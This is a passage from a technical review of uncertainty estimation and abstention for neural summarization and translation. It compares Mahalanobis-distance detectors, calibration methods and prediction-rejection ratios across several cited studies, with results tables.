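Input-side RMD is clearly inadequate for a system that must refuse anything from outside the BBC, and binary logits solve that problem with little compute. But a detector that stops 982 of 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles would discard many acceptable summaries, because the summaries of those articles were only about a tenth worse than those of BBC articles. Input-side RMD stops fewer of them, so it may suit a general news summarizer better.

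The counts also depend on how common unfamiliar texts are. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 articles come from the BBC and 500 from CNN or the Daily Mail. A system using output RMD would refuse about 374 of the 500, but also 475 BBC articles. More than half of the refused articles would be familiar ones, whose summaries have the highest average rating.

The translation detectors let much more through. The next table gives the same counts for sentences, at a threshold that accepts 950 of 1,000 in-domain sentences:

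| Detector | newstest2014, input | newstest2014, output | IT, input | IT, output | Koran, input | Koran, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD | 828 | 842 | 291 | 373 | 221 | 243 |
| Binary logits | 686 | 708 | 205 | 287 | 226 | 194 |

Letting newstest2014 through does little harm, since the Google model translated it well. The Koran is more worrying because its translations were the worst in the Google study, and about a fifth of its sentences pass either detector. A translation service would need perplexity or a quality estimator to catch the ones translated badly.

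### Later work on abstention

In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried to make a summarization model's own confidence more reliable. They fine-tuned T5 on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit TIFU, and withheld the summaries with the lowest average log-probability per token. They compared the ordinary model to versions that used dropout, ensembles of ten models, or SNGP, which changes the network's last layer so that its confidence reflects distance from the training data.

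Combining SNGP with an ensemble generally gave a better quality-abstention curve than the ensemble alone on all three datasets. Part of this gain may come from better summaries rather than better abstention, because the combination also had higher ROUGE-1 scores before the system withheld anything. Ensembles did not help on CNN/DailyMail. Dropout lowered the average ROUGE-1 on Reddit stories from 26.1 to 24.3, so a system that used it would start with worse summaries. The study did not test a density score fitted to an unchanged model, which would take less computation.

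Other studies use a measure that includes the missing comparison with random abstention. The *prediction-rejection ratio* is

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area for the score} - \text{area for random abstention}}{\text{area for perfect abstention} - \text{area for random abstention}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect abstention, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the example with five summaries, the mean of the five averages is 3.77 when the score decides the order of abstention, 4 with perfect abstention and 3 with random abstention, so the ratio is about 0.77.

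In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) used this ratio to test density scores on two decoder-only models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. MD and RMD computed from averaged embeddings mostly did no better than random abstention, with ratios near or below zero, although Ren and colleagues had expected their method to carry over to such models.

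This contradicts the Google results less than it may seem to. The 2025 study calculated the ratio separately for each dataset, so separating news from chats did not raise a score's ratio. The Google study also found density to be a weak signal on familiar text, where output RMD had almost no relation to quality.

The 2025 study then changed its method to measure the distance of every generated token at every layer before averaging over tokens. It fitted the Gaussians to tokens from good responses only, which raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two question-answering datasets. A linear regression then combined the distances from all layers, and the final step added the probability of the whole output. The table shows the results for Llama on three summarization datasets. The study measured quality with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences with a reference, and AlignScore, a trained model that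 estimates whether one text supports another.

| Score | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore | SAMSum, ROUGE-L | SAMSum, AlignScore | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | −0.343 | −0.128 | 0.452 | 0.218 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| Perplexity | −0.384 | −0.108 | 0.080 | 0.308 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| Token distances and probability, one regression | 0.372 | 0.179 | 0.383 | 0.408 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
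| Token distances and probability, hybrid score | 0.395 | 0.187 | 0.486 | 0.297 | 0.126 | 0.048 |

On XSum, abstaining by perplexity would be worse than abstaining at random, although perplexity predicted the quality of PEGASUS's summaries on the same dataset. A developer therefore can't assume that perplexity will work on a new model. The combined scores do well on XSum and SAMSum, but on CNN/DailyMail they do worse than perplexity alone, especially when AlignScore is the quality measure.

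The combined scores added only 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that sample several outputs added 315% to 700%. The combined scores need examples with known quality, but 200 to 500 were nearly enough on most datasets. Transfer to a new domain is a harder problem. When Vazhentsev and colleagues left SAMSum out of the training data, the single regression's ratio on SAMSum fell from 0.383 to 0.207 by ROUGE-L, well below the 0.452 for output probability alone. The hybrid score fell only to 0.413. Ren and colleagues' regression could have the same weakness, since it also learned from labelled examples.

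Combining scores also helped in a newer translation test. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports ratios of 0.61 to 0.64 for its best combination on German-English translation with three language models. CoCoA, a method that combines the output's probability with the agreement between sampled outputs, reached 0.58 to 0.61. Sampling takes far more compute than a density score, so a translation service would have to decide whether the extra quality justifies the compute.

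A ratio that works well on one task may not work well on the next. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distances, on three language models and four datasets. One dataset contains summaries and other texts in which human annotators marked every passage that the source did not support. The link between uncertainty and such errors varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially between tasks and models. A developer should therefore have people rate a few hundred outputs from the system's own traffic, and use those ratings to plot the quality-abstention curve before choosing a score or a threshold.
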